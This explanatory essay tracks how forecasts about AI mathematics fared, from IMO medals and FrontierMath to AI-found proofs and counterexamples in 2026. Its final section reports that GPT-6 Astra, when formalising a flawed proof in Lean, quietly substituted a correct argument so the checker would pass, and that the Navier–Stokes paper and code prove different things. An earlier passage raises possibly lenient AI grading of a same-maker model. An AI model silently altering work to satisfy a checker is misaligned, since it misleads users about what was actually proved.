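At the 2024 IMO, Google's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, and its geometry program AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four problems. They scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. But they took two to three days, and people had first translated the problems into formal language. Tao pointed out both departures from contest conditions, though he thought the self-awarded full marks were fair for proofs that a checker had verified.

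The result was close to what Christiano had imagined in 2021, with a theorem prover solving the kinds of problems that suit machines. It could not have won Yudkowsky the bet even in a year when 28 points were enough for gold, because the system had used far too much time.

A year later, OpenAI and Google each reported 35 points from systems that read the problems and wrote their proofs in English within the contest's time limits. Both systems solved Problems 1 to 5 and failed on Problem 6, earning exactly the minimum score for gold.

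OpenAI's core team were Wei, Brown and Sheryl Hsu, and the final push lasted about two months. They told Sequoia Capital that Wei had a new technique, which many colleagues had doubted, for reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to mark. The difficulty of marking was the obstacle Tao had described. The team hasn't explained how the technique gets around it, but they say it wasn't designed for the IMO. They also let the model think for hours and ran a lot of computation in parallel, with several agents. They put a great deal of computing into Problem 6, but the model still ended with "no answer".

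Tao's "it won't happen" could refer to the AI olympiad or to an AI doing well enough to take part in one. A common contest on his terms did not quite happen, because official coordinators marked Google's proofs but OpenAI arranged its own marking. His reason, that AI did not perform well enough within the time limit, was fair for the models publicly available in June but wrong as a forecast for July.

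### Scoring the probabilities

Giving an event an 8% chance does not rule it out, so it would be unfair to say only that the forecast failed. A common measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Christiano's 8% scores (0.08 − 1)² ≈ 0.85, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens.

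| Forecaster | Event | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Gold, 2022–2025 | 8% | Yes | 0.85 |
| Yudkowsky | Gold, 2022–2025 | 16% | Yes | 0.71 |
| Manifold traders | Gold, 2022–2025 | 45% | Yes | 0.30 |
| Manifold traders | Gold in 2025 | 52% | Yes | 0.23 |
| Epoch AI | A language model solves three problems in 2025 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Christiano | Hardest problem solved, 2022–2025 | 4% | No | 0.002 |

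The comparison favours the later forecasts. Epoch AI made its forecast shortly before the contest, and the traders had already seen AlphaProof win silver, while Christiano and Yudkowsky made theirs more than three years earlier. The Manifold prices are also only snapshots of markets that moved a good deal.

Yudkowsky won the bet, but he would have scored better by saying 50%. He had said "at least" 16% and might have gone higher with more thought. Christiano invited him to name a larger number so that he could claim more credit if he was right. Yudkowsky didn't name one, so Christiano treated the 16% as exact.

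Before the result, Christiano had also calculated how much it should count in favor of his forecast or Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that he had, so a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, the amount of evidence that doubles one side's odds against the other. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain only log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit, because both had expected that outcome. One bit isn't much, and he warned that neither of them had thought very carefully about the question. Still, he expected gold to raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

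The 4% forecast did well, although AlphaProof had solved Problem 6, usually the hardest, in 2024. Christiano had expected some final problems to suit machines, so his rule switched to Problem 3 if that one was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra. This happened in 2024, and AlphaProof did not solve Problem 3. In 2025 the rule selected Problem 6, which neither company solved. His doubts about language models solving hard combinatorics problems therefore held until the deadline, though his doubts about gold did not.

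### What the 2025 marks establish

Google submitted its proofs to the IMO's coordinators, while OpenAI hired its own graders, three former medallists who had to agree on every proof. OpenAI's grading is weaker evidence, particularly because its score was exactly at the gold-medal threshold. But OpenAI published the proofs, so anyone who doubted the marks could look for mistakes. The team considered having ChatGPT rewrite them first, because Wei found their style "a little atrocious", but posted the originals for transparency. Epoch AI reviewed both companies' proofs and considered all five solutions free of logical gaps.

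The coordinators confirmed that Google's proofs were correct, but they could not check how the system produced them. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the mathematician Emily Riehl quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computing used, any human involvement, and whether anyone could reproduce the results.

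Secret human help would have been a serious problem for every forecast about AI. There is no evidence that it happened, and it was no longer needed to explain the results once public models scored above 95% on the 2026 USAMO in independent tests.

The cost of OpenAI's result remains unknown. Gary Marcus, who called the result impressive, asked how much each problem had cost, and The Decoder reported that the company withheld this and other details. Tao had raised the same issue about AlphaProof, saying that an approach won't scale if it needs three days of Google's servers for one school-level problem. The cost matters for a forecast that AI would soon be a cheap assistant for mathematicians, but not for the bet, which limited the hours and not the number of computers.

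Riehl's main complaint is that such systems often write many solutions and submit the one they judge best. She compares this to several students who work separately, then meet and hand in only their best solution. Human contestants would also score higher if they could do that.

Making many attempts can greatly improve a model's chance of success. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, 32 attempts will include at least one correct proof with probability 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. But the model still has to recognise a correct proof, and if it picks one of its attempts at random, its chance of success is still 10%. MathArena used knockout tournaments to select among public models' proofs of the same 2025 problems, with results between those of perfect and random selection. The tournaments raised the scores considerably but still left every model short of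 bronze.

Riehl is right that this makes a comparison with individual teenagers unfair. Whether it affects a forecast depends on who selects the proofs, and whether they do so before or after marking. In his comment on Manifold, Christiano allowed a system to write many candidate proofs as long as it submitted only one for marking. He ruled out a company making a hundred full attempts at the contest and reporting whichever won gold, because the company would then be choosing with the marks already known. OpenAI and Google each submitted one set of proofs. If their systems also selected those proofs from among many, they did so without knowing the marks, which requires some of the judgement that the models of March 2025 lacked.

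Christiano had said in advance that he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and he confirmed afterwards that the market should resolve as "yes".

Manifold's narrower question, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), however, resolved as "no" because both winning systems were experimental. The narrower market tied to the Grand Challenge and the AIMO presumably did too, since in the last trades that Struct lists, a "yes" share that could have paid a dollar cost a tenth of a cent. If these were the terms behind the odds of under 20%, the sceptical traders were right about the question they had bet on, though they may still have been surprised by what AI could do.

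### An easy paper with one very hard problem

Epoch AI accepted the gold medals but argued in August 2025 that they revealed little about progress. It based this on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. An IMO normally has two easy problems, two medium ones and two hard ones. In 2025, Chen rated the first five problems between 5 and 25, which is easy to medium, and the sixth 50, which he calls brutal. Only one other IMO since 2000 has had five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems in that time have been rated 50.

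AI systems had already solved harder problems than the first five. AlphaProof solved Problem 6 from 2024, which was rated 40, and Google's Deep Think solved a USAMO problem rated 30 in May 2025. Epoch AI also notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public model, solved the new IMO problem rated 25 in the best of its four runs, although Riehl writes that no public model produced a completely correct solution. The new IMO paper had no problems rated between 25 and 50, which could have shown how much better the new systems were.

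The proofs contained few surprises. Problem 1, the easiest for people, is about a triangle of dots with n dots along each side, and n straight lines that together pass through all of them. It asks how many of the lines can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle. The key is that when n is 4 or more, one of the lines must run along a side. There are 3n − 3 dots around the edge, and a line that doesn't run along a side can hit at most two of them, so n such lines would cover only 2n edge dots at most, which isn't enough. Removing that side and its line leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind with the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this leads down to n = 3, which is small enough to work through by hand. Chen's solution makes the reduction in a sentence, while the AI systems needed paragraphs of algebra, which Epoch AI attributes to a lack of spatial intuition.

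Problem 3 was the hardest problem the two systems solved. It gives a condition that a function must satisfy for all positive whole numbers, and a solver who tries prime numbers soon sees how to solve it. Both systems solved it the way people do.

No language model found the right answer to Problem 6, according to Epoch AI. The problem asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 by 2025 grid so that every row and column has exactly one square left uncovered. An obvious arrangement uses 4,048 tiles, but the minimum is 2,112. A full solution also requires a proof that no arrangement uses fewer.

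Christiano had expected that if AI won gold, it would be in a lucky year, and by Epoch AI's account 2025 was one. If a typical second hard problem had replaced one of the easier ones, both gold-medal systems might have won silver. Before the contest, Epoch AI had warned in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* that medals are "a fickle metric", because the threshold depends on what people find hard. AlphaProof won silver but solved a harder problem than either gold-medal system did.

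Epoch AI was asking how difficult a problem AI could solve at its best, whereas the sceptics of early 2025 had complained that models wrote confident nonsense and couldn't tell it from a proof. Five complete proofs from one submission were strong evidence against that complaint. Epoch AI agreed that reliability was the real accomplishment, especially since no program can mark proofs written in English with certainty.

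### Perfect scores in 2026

After the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (which runs the social network RedNote) announced full marks for their systems, Celia and dots-note-3.0. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that companies received the problems after the contestants had sat the exam and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human help and that the IMO's organisers did the grading. Seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks, which is 42 points.

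The Romanian newspaper Jurnalul (2026) also reports that the IMO marked both entries. But the description of how the systems worked comes from the companies, and Dolinar's caution from the year before still applies, since an official mark would confirm the proofs but not the methods.

A perfect score includes the hardest problem, whichever one that is, so if the marks are right, the event to which Christiano had given a 4% chance happened one year after his deadline. The exam's difficulty also matters less than it did in 2025, because no problem was left unsolved.

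Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, also privately tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI on the problems, and reported on LinkedIn that each had scored a perfect 42. Jurnalul, citing unnamed analysts, says that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded the proofs. If so, the scores are much less certain than official ones. Language models used to mark proofs far too generously, and although some had become good at it by 2026, a Claude-based grader would have been marking a model from its own maker. Claude Fable 5's perfect score in the AutoFyn tests, where past medallists reviewed the proofs, makes Das's result for Anthropic more believable, but not his results for the other three companies.

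Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is the most relevant model for the forecasts because anyone can download its parameters. Metaculus users had expected an open-source AI to win gold in about 2026, and 42 points would be more than enough for that. Das's test is the only evidence, so it is still unclear whether their forecast was correct.

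## The claim that contest skill would not carry over to research

After AI systems won gold at the July 2025 olympiad, several mathematicians and AI critics praised the result but doubted that it brought AI much closer to research. Ernest Davis and Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, wrote that contest skills are "far from the most important skills in original math research". They noted that many medallists become competent but not outstanding mathematicians, and that many outstanding ones never did well in contests. Scientific American quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, who arrived at Cambridge as a student with an IMO gold medal but was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there".

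A contestant knows that each problem has a solution, that a good student can find it in an hour or two, and that it uses a fairly small set of techniques. A researcher has none of these assurances, since the statement may be false and the right method may belong to another field or not exist yet. In a statement reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said that Olympiad contestants have an average of an hour and a half per problem, whereas good research takes months or years. Litt thought the obstacles to AI doing research alone probably included difficulty with long-term planning and consistency, a lack of training data, and unclear rewards.

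Emily Riehl, who had objected to comparisons between AI systems and teenage contestants, also found that models' arguments about standard topics in her field tended to be correct, but their arguments at the frontier were subtly wrong. The answers from every model she tried relied on the assumption that a certain theory works the same way for weak infinite-dimensional categories as for ordinary ones, which specialists know to be false.

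Most of these claims were cautious. Litt said some of the obstacles might already be gone, and Buzzard's story is about a delay, since he did become a research mathematician.

### Schmidt's forecast and Litt's bet

By Davis and Marcus's account, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had predicted before the olympiad that there would be AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year. They called this "pure fantasy". They wrote that an AI system had proved only one theorem of even middling importance on its own, the Robbins conjecture about the axioms of Boolean algebra, in 1996. They did not expect an olympiad medal to change this immediately.

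In March 2025, Litt had already made a longer-term bet with Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and co-founder of Mechanize, which builds reinforcement learning environments. Besiroglu would win if the best AI models of March 2030 could write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 by the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Besiroglu staked $250, and Litt gave him three-to-one odds.

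Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, sets out the other terms. The AI has to do new research on its own, without detailed mathematical guidance, and can use at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt, the judge, said the AI should be able to do this repeatedly, but he would expect Besiroglu to win if an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis by itself before 2030.

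At these odds, Litt would break even if AI had a 25% chance of succeeding (0.25 × $750 = 0.75 × $250), so he presumably thought the chance was lower. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* quotes him as saying at the time that AI would quite likely be involved in such a paper by 2030 but was "quite unlikely" to produce one on its own.

### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a test meant to be closer to research than any contest. Mathematicians expected AI to need years to solve the problems. In July 2025, Epoch AI added Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. That October, Epoch AI still estimated in a newsletter that the models of the day could solve less than 70% of FrontierMath.

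In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and then solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's report that month, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The scores from 2025 and 2026 are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems. Some of the early scores may have been too low because of the errors. Still, if "years" meant at least two, the November 2024 forecast failed, even on problems harder than the ones it was about.

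FrontierMath can't settle whether models can do research, because at least one person had already solved every problem in it.

### The first open problems and First Proof

In January 2026, Litt still saw little sign that models could do research. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, he described the hardest problems they could solve as "about the level of a contest problem". By then, AI had solved a few open problems from the hundreds that Paul Erdős left behind. People at OpenAI had withdrawn one such claim in October 2025 because the solutions were already in print. Litt thought the open problems AI had really solved were about as hard as easy or medium IMO problems. Howlett (2026) also described them as minor in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*.

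Litt said models had not yet solved problems that require creativity. In algebraic geometry, his own field, they mostly looked for the statement in the literature and added one or two steps of reasoning. He thought their biggest handicap, in mathematics as in other jobs, was that they could not do anything that takes a person six months.

A month later he was less sure. A group of mathematicians had started First Proof, a test that used problems they had solved but whose solutions they had not published, so no model could have learned the answers. They gave AI companies and anyone else a week to prove ten statements. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that five of OpenAI's proofs appeared to be correct. Google's system Aletheia seemed to solve six, though experts disagreed about one. Together, AI systems may have solved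 as many as eight of the ten problems, if partial solutions are counted.

This pilot round had few controls. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, OpenAI gave its model no proof strategies, but experts reviewed the output and asked the model to expand some answers. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI called the round a "chaotic sprint" and admitted that the methodology needed much improvement.

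The results were nonetheless better than Litt had expected, and they prompted him to write an essay. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes the passage where he says he now expects to lose the bet. He wrote that he had misjudged even the existing models, let alone future ones.

The organisers ran a stricter second round, with results in June. They collected ten new problems from a wider range of fields, admitted only publicly available models, and paid experts to grade the proofs (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). A proof passed if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, the standard journals use to accept a paper with small revisions. OpenAI and three academic groups took part.

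OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro got four or five problems right. The best system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, got six or seven. It was built around the same OpenAI model but could consult others, including Claude and Gemini, when that model got stuck. In one case an AI succeeded with a strategy that the people who wrote the problem had thought of but found too tedious to carry out. In others, the systems ran up almost $1,000 in charges and got the answer wrong. The graders also had to work through a lot of worthless text, and many proofs used earlier results without citing them.

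GPT-5.5 had scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO, but even the Pro version got only four or five out of ten on new research problems. The drop supports those who said that contests and research are different, though most of them had led readers to expect a much lower score. The test was easier than research in one respect, since the models didn't have to decide which problems were worth attempting.

In April 2026, Quanta Magazine wrote in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* that some AI results were as good as discoveries in professional journals but that no single one was yet "a world-beating breakthrough", an assessment that was out of date five weeks later.

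### How many pairs of points can be one unit apart

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can form a square with sides of length 1, which gives four such pairs, or two equilateral triangles that share a side, which gives five, the most possible. The hard part is determining how fast the maximum grows as n increases.

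A large square grid of n points has about 2n pairs one unit apart, because each point has four neighbours at that distance and each pair involves two points. Erdős found in 1946 that the same grid gives more pairs if one chooses a longer distance and shrinks the grid until that distance is 1. Each point away from the edge has 8 others at distance √5, because 5 = 1² + 2² and the two steps can go in any direction and either order. At distance √65 it has 16, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². At √1105 it has 32.

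These numbers are products of primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4: 65 is 5 × 13, and 1105 is 5 × 13 × 17. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of neighbours. But the primes keep getting larger, so the grid has to grow much faster than the number of neighbours does. In the end, Erdős's method gives about

n^(1 + C ÷ log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. Since log log n grows without limit, though very slowly, the exponent sinks towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. The best known upper limit, from 1984, is proportional to n^(4/3), so there was plenty of room for him to be wrong.

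OpenAI's model proved that, for infinitely many n, some arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a positive constant that does not shrink as n grows.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, explain how the disproof works and give a simpler version. A grid point can be written as a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Algebraic number theory has richer number systems of the same kind, in which a single number has f positions in the plane at once. Erdős kept f at 1 and used more and more primes, whereas the new construction keeps the primes fixed and increases f. In the simplified version, the single prime 101 is enough, because it splits into more and more factors as f grows. From these factors one can build a huge stock of numbers that lie one unit from zero in all f positions.

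The last step is to take a suitable block of numbers from the system and plot each at just one of its positions. This gives a set of points in the plane, and any two points whose numbers differ by a number from the stock are one unit apart.

The gain comes from both counts growing exponentially with f. Suppose, for illustration, that each increase of f by 1 multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of neighbours per point by 2. Then n = 1000ᶠ, and each point has about 2ᶠ neighbours, or about n^0.1. This is a fixed power of n, whereas the number of neighbours per point in Erdős's grid grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

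The true power is much smaller. OpenAI's proof gave no figure for δ, and the simplified proof gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance* (Senger, 2026) reports that Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, soon raised δ to 0.014114. Even if n is 1 followed by a hundred zeros, n^0.014 is only about 25. The result matters for understanding long-run growth, and nobody would use it to arrange a realistic number of points.

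### Why specialists thought it a real advance

Noga Alon, a leading combinatorialist, believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about this problem. On 16 April, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, had included it in a list of the ten best to show that Erdős's problems were not all trivial ones that nobody had tried. He expected AI to make some progress on at least a couple of the ten eventually, but not within a month.

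Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals*, he would have recommended it "without any hesitation". Litt called it the first result by an AI working alone that he found exciting in itself. Within a week, researchers had adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

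Much of the credit goes to the model alone. OpenAI says it was testing a general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős problems. The model produced the mathematics in one go, and people then used OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, to improve the presentation. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a formal check of the proof in 14,831 lines of Lean, which assumes only two earlier theorems without proof.

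According to Bloom, people had missed it because someone had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a statement that Erdős always said was true, believe that other number systems were worth exploring, and know the relevant number theory well enough to finish. Few people met even two of these conditions.

Sawin also points out that richer number systems improve the bound only if the system itself keeps changing. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one richer system and let the set of points grow inside it, but this gives the same bound as before whichever system one picks, so richer systems seem not to help. Jacob Tsimerman, another number theorist, had briefly looked for a counterexample along these lines and had thought of letting f grow. Such constructions are hard to keep track of and often fail, and he made no progress.

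Melanie Matchett Wood, also a number theorist, was less impressed by the model's advantage over people. She believes that if the experts who studied its proof had instead spent the same time looking for a counterexample, they would have found one. But nobody had a reason to bring them together until the model produced a claimed proof. She also warned that one success doesn't show how often AI-generated proofs have been wrong, and she complained that the model's paper didn't cite closely related work.

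### The Jacobian counterexample

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that the company's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is almost 90 years old. The conjecture is about rules that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. It holds that if such a rule changes areas, or volumes in higher dimensions, by the same nonzero factor everywhere, then another polynomial rule reverses it. For example, the rule that turns (x, y) into (x, y + x²) leaves areas unchanged, and the rule that turns (u, v) into (u, v − u²) reverses it.

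The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that the conjecture is false, and that the proof is a list of polynomials a mathematician can check by hand. Gowers said this was the first time AI had solved a problem outside his own field that was well known enough that he already knew it.

Accounts differ on how much help Fable had, which matters for predictions about AI working without guidance. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, says it worked alone, but the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki cautioned that the result did not come from a one-line prompt.

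### Whether a counterexample shows less than a proof

The mathematician Andrew Blumberg said the Jacobian result was just what he would expect from AI and "tells us essentially nothing". According to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, his reason was that there are too many polynomials for people to check, but not too many for machines.

Gowers had made a more careful version of this argument about unit distances. He misheard the news and thought that the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians were finished, and was relieved the next morning to learn that it was a disproof. He thought a proof would have required a major new idea, whereas he could at least imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

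To make this precise, Gowers suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. If the hints take up k bits, an expert without them could try all 2ᵏ possibilities. Ten bits would require up to 1,024 attempts, which a machine can manage, but 40 bits would require about a trillion. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. Sawin suggested that another would be to use number systems of higher and higher degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers guessed that the full set would be fairly short. He thought it would be much longer for Guth and Katz's proof about the number of different distances among n points, because that proof used several ideas with no obvious connection to the problem.

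This explains well why AI succeeded on some famous problems before others, but the unit-distance result was more than a search. The Jacobian counterexample is a finite object that one can check with algebra, while the unit-distance counterexample is an infinite family of arrangements. Checking it takes a proof that the necessary number systems exist and contain enough numbers of the right kind. The disproof is therefore a theorem, and specialists found its proof ingenious.

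Blumberg's version is weaker, even for the Jacobian conjecture. There are infinitely many polynomials, so a machine can't check them all either and needs some way to narrow the search. According to Alberto, Terence Tao studied the counterexample and thought it "highly unlikely" that Fable had found it by brute force.

Models have proved conjectures as well as finding counterexamples. Ten days before the Jacobian announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a public OpenAI model, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which was about 50 years old. The conjecture says that in any network of points and lines where no single line is the only link between two parts, there is a collection of closed loops that together use each line exactly twice. In a cube, the outlines of the six faces do this, because each edge belongs to two faces. The prompt told the model to spend at least eight hours on the problem,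 but it returned a proof after one. *Beyond the Library* describes a Lean version of the full argument, which again relies on some earlier results.

On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results from an early version of Astra. Some were counterexamples, but others were theorems. One theorem settled Ehrhart's conjecture about the largest possible volume of certain shapes, in every dimension, and another set new upper limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. OpenAI said that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files contain no unproved steps.

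Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried without success, which was Wood's complaint too. Experts who read the 249-page manuscript were frustrated by its lack of academic rigour, according to Scientific American. These are good reasons not to infer a success rate from the ten results, though they don't support the argument that AI can find counterexamples but not proofs.

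By early August, AI had still not solved any problem in the two hardest categories of Epoch AI's collection of unsolved problems. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried Astra on other major problems without success, and that Astra was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures.

### How the predictions turned out

The claim that skill at contests doesn't guarantee skill at research was correct. The models of early 2026 were nearly perfect at olympiads and much less reliable on First Proof. The stronger suggestion, that research would stay out of reach for a long time because it takes people much longer than contest problems do, was proved wrong within ten months of the olympiad. A problem's age was a poor guide to how long a model would need to solve it. The unit-distance problem, for example, stayed open for 80 years partly because most people working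 on it were trying to prove a false statement.

Schmidt made his one-year forecast before the 2025 olympiad, so its deadline had passed by July 2026. If a world-class mathematician must choose good questions and develop new theory as well as solve problems, no AI qualified by then, and the forecast failed. By that definition, Davis and Marcus were right to reject it, but they were wrong to call it pure fantasy, because by May 2026 a model had settled a famous problem that leading mathematicians had failed to solve. Their remark that AI had proved only one theorem of middling importance on its own was also out of date by then.

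Litt conceded his bet in early August 2026, soon after OpenAI announced the ten results and more than three years before the deadline. He told Be Giant that no AI had yet written a paper of the kind he and Besiroglu had in mind, but that he expected one very soon. He had assumed that a model that could write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, and that it would need the skills a human mathematician uses. Instead, the models did excellent work in what he called "a fairly small sliver" of mathematics, and made up for the skills they lacked with superhuman ability in other areas.

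The prediction behind the bet is still undecided on its original terms. The unit-distance proof uses number theory to solve a geometry problem, and one paper doesn't show that a model can write such papers repeatedly. The Riemann proof of November 2026 comes close to the exception Litt allowed, but that exception was for an AI working by itself, and Alpöge steered Claude towards the proof.

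## The Millennium problems and the other results of autumn 2026

In 2026, superforecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve an additional Millennium problem by the end of the year, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The word "additional" suggests that they made this forecast after OpenAI solved one in September, though it may refer only to the Poincaré conjecture, which a mathematician proved in the early 2000s.

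The newsletter also reports that Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and that prediction markets gave a proof low odds. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof came out, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

Journalists were cautious too. In August, Anthropic asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic said Claude couldn't resolve it but found a different result about the Riemann zeta function. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That was fair about the August result, but Claude and Alpöge had a proof of the hypothesis three months later.

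### A fluid that speeds up without limit

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. They treat a fluid as continuous, with no molecules. The Millennium problem asks whether a fluid in three dimensions that starts out moving smoothly will always keep moving smoothly, or whether its speed can become infinite somewhere within a finite time. Mathematicians call this a singularity, or blow-up. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, tends to prevent blow-up by smoothing out the motion.

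In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026), OpenAI announced a proof that a blow-up can happen. In its example, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inward, becoming longer and thinner as it speeds up. The official problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that smooth motion continues, while proving C or D would show that it can break down. OpenAI says its proof establishes both C and D.

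One form of the equations shows why this was hard:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − ν∆u

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f the outside force. It is easy to write down a motion u that blows up and calculate the force that would produce it, but normally that force blows up too. The hard part is finding a motion for which the terms on the right blow up but cancel so precisely that f stays smooth.

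Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already done most of the work needed for the solution. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they built blow-ups from an infinite cascade of smooth layers. By 2023 they had done this for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but the combined force was too rough to meet the conditions of the prize. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story.

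OpenAI's staff started work on the Millennium problems on 1 September, after they heard rumours that someone had solved two of them. They gave all the open problems, and some easier questions, to an unreleased model that they describe as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Many copies of the model worked in parallel as agents that could message each other, run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

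The agents first succeeded on one of the easier questions. Nearly 100 of them worked for about 50 hours and showed that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up even without an outside force. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They also switched to a newer version of the model as its training continued, and used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group of agents and pass them to the others. The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version.

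OpenAI's staff chose the problem, decided when to concentrate on it and carried ideas between groups. If their follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, as OpenAI says, the staff did not supply the key mathematics. Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who was working on related problems with Alpöge, has suggested that OpenAI may have benefited from their work. OpenAI says it did not see that work before they published it.

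The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems in total. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the cost at several million dollars. Agents were taken off the other Millennium problems partway through, so the model's failure to solve them that week is weak evidence of how hard they are for AI.

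On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed the stronger result that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. News of the Riemann hypothesis overshadowed it the same day.

### When the code and the paper differ

OpenAI published a 166-page paper along with the Lean code, and many readers assumed that the code confirmed the paper. A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that OpenAI's paper and code contain different arguments.

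They illustrate this with a school-level example. Suppose someone wants to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and factorises it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, since at x = 0 the factorised version gives −1 and the original gives 1. The right factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When a user gave GPT-6 Astra the wrong proof and asked for a Lean version, the model quietly used the right factorisation and produced code that Lean accepted. The code proves the theorem, but the user's proof is still wrong.

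A model translating a proof into Lean usually revises its code until the checker accepts it. This process doesn't reward the model for keeping to the original argument. If the original contains a mistake, the process rewards departing from it, because the checker would reject a faithful translation.

Bastounis and colleagues found two such departures in the Navier–Stokes proof. One is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns solving an auxiliary equation. As stated in the paper, the lemma needs m + 4 derivatives of the input to control the first m derivatives of the solution. The corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it proves less. The difference comes from an infinite sum over pairs of whole numbers. The terms in the paper shrink like the inverse cube of the distance from zero, which is just fast enough for the sum to be finite. The Lean version uses one more derivative to make them shrink like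 the inverse fourth power.

The other departure is that the code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, by a different method. The two bounds are hard to compare.

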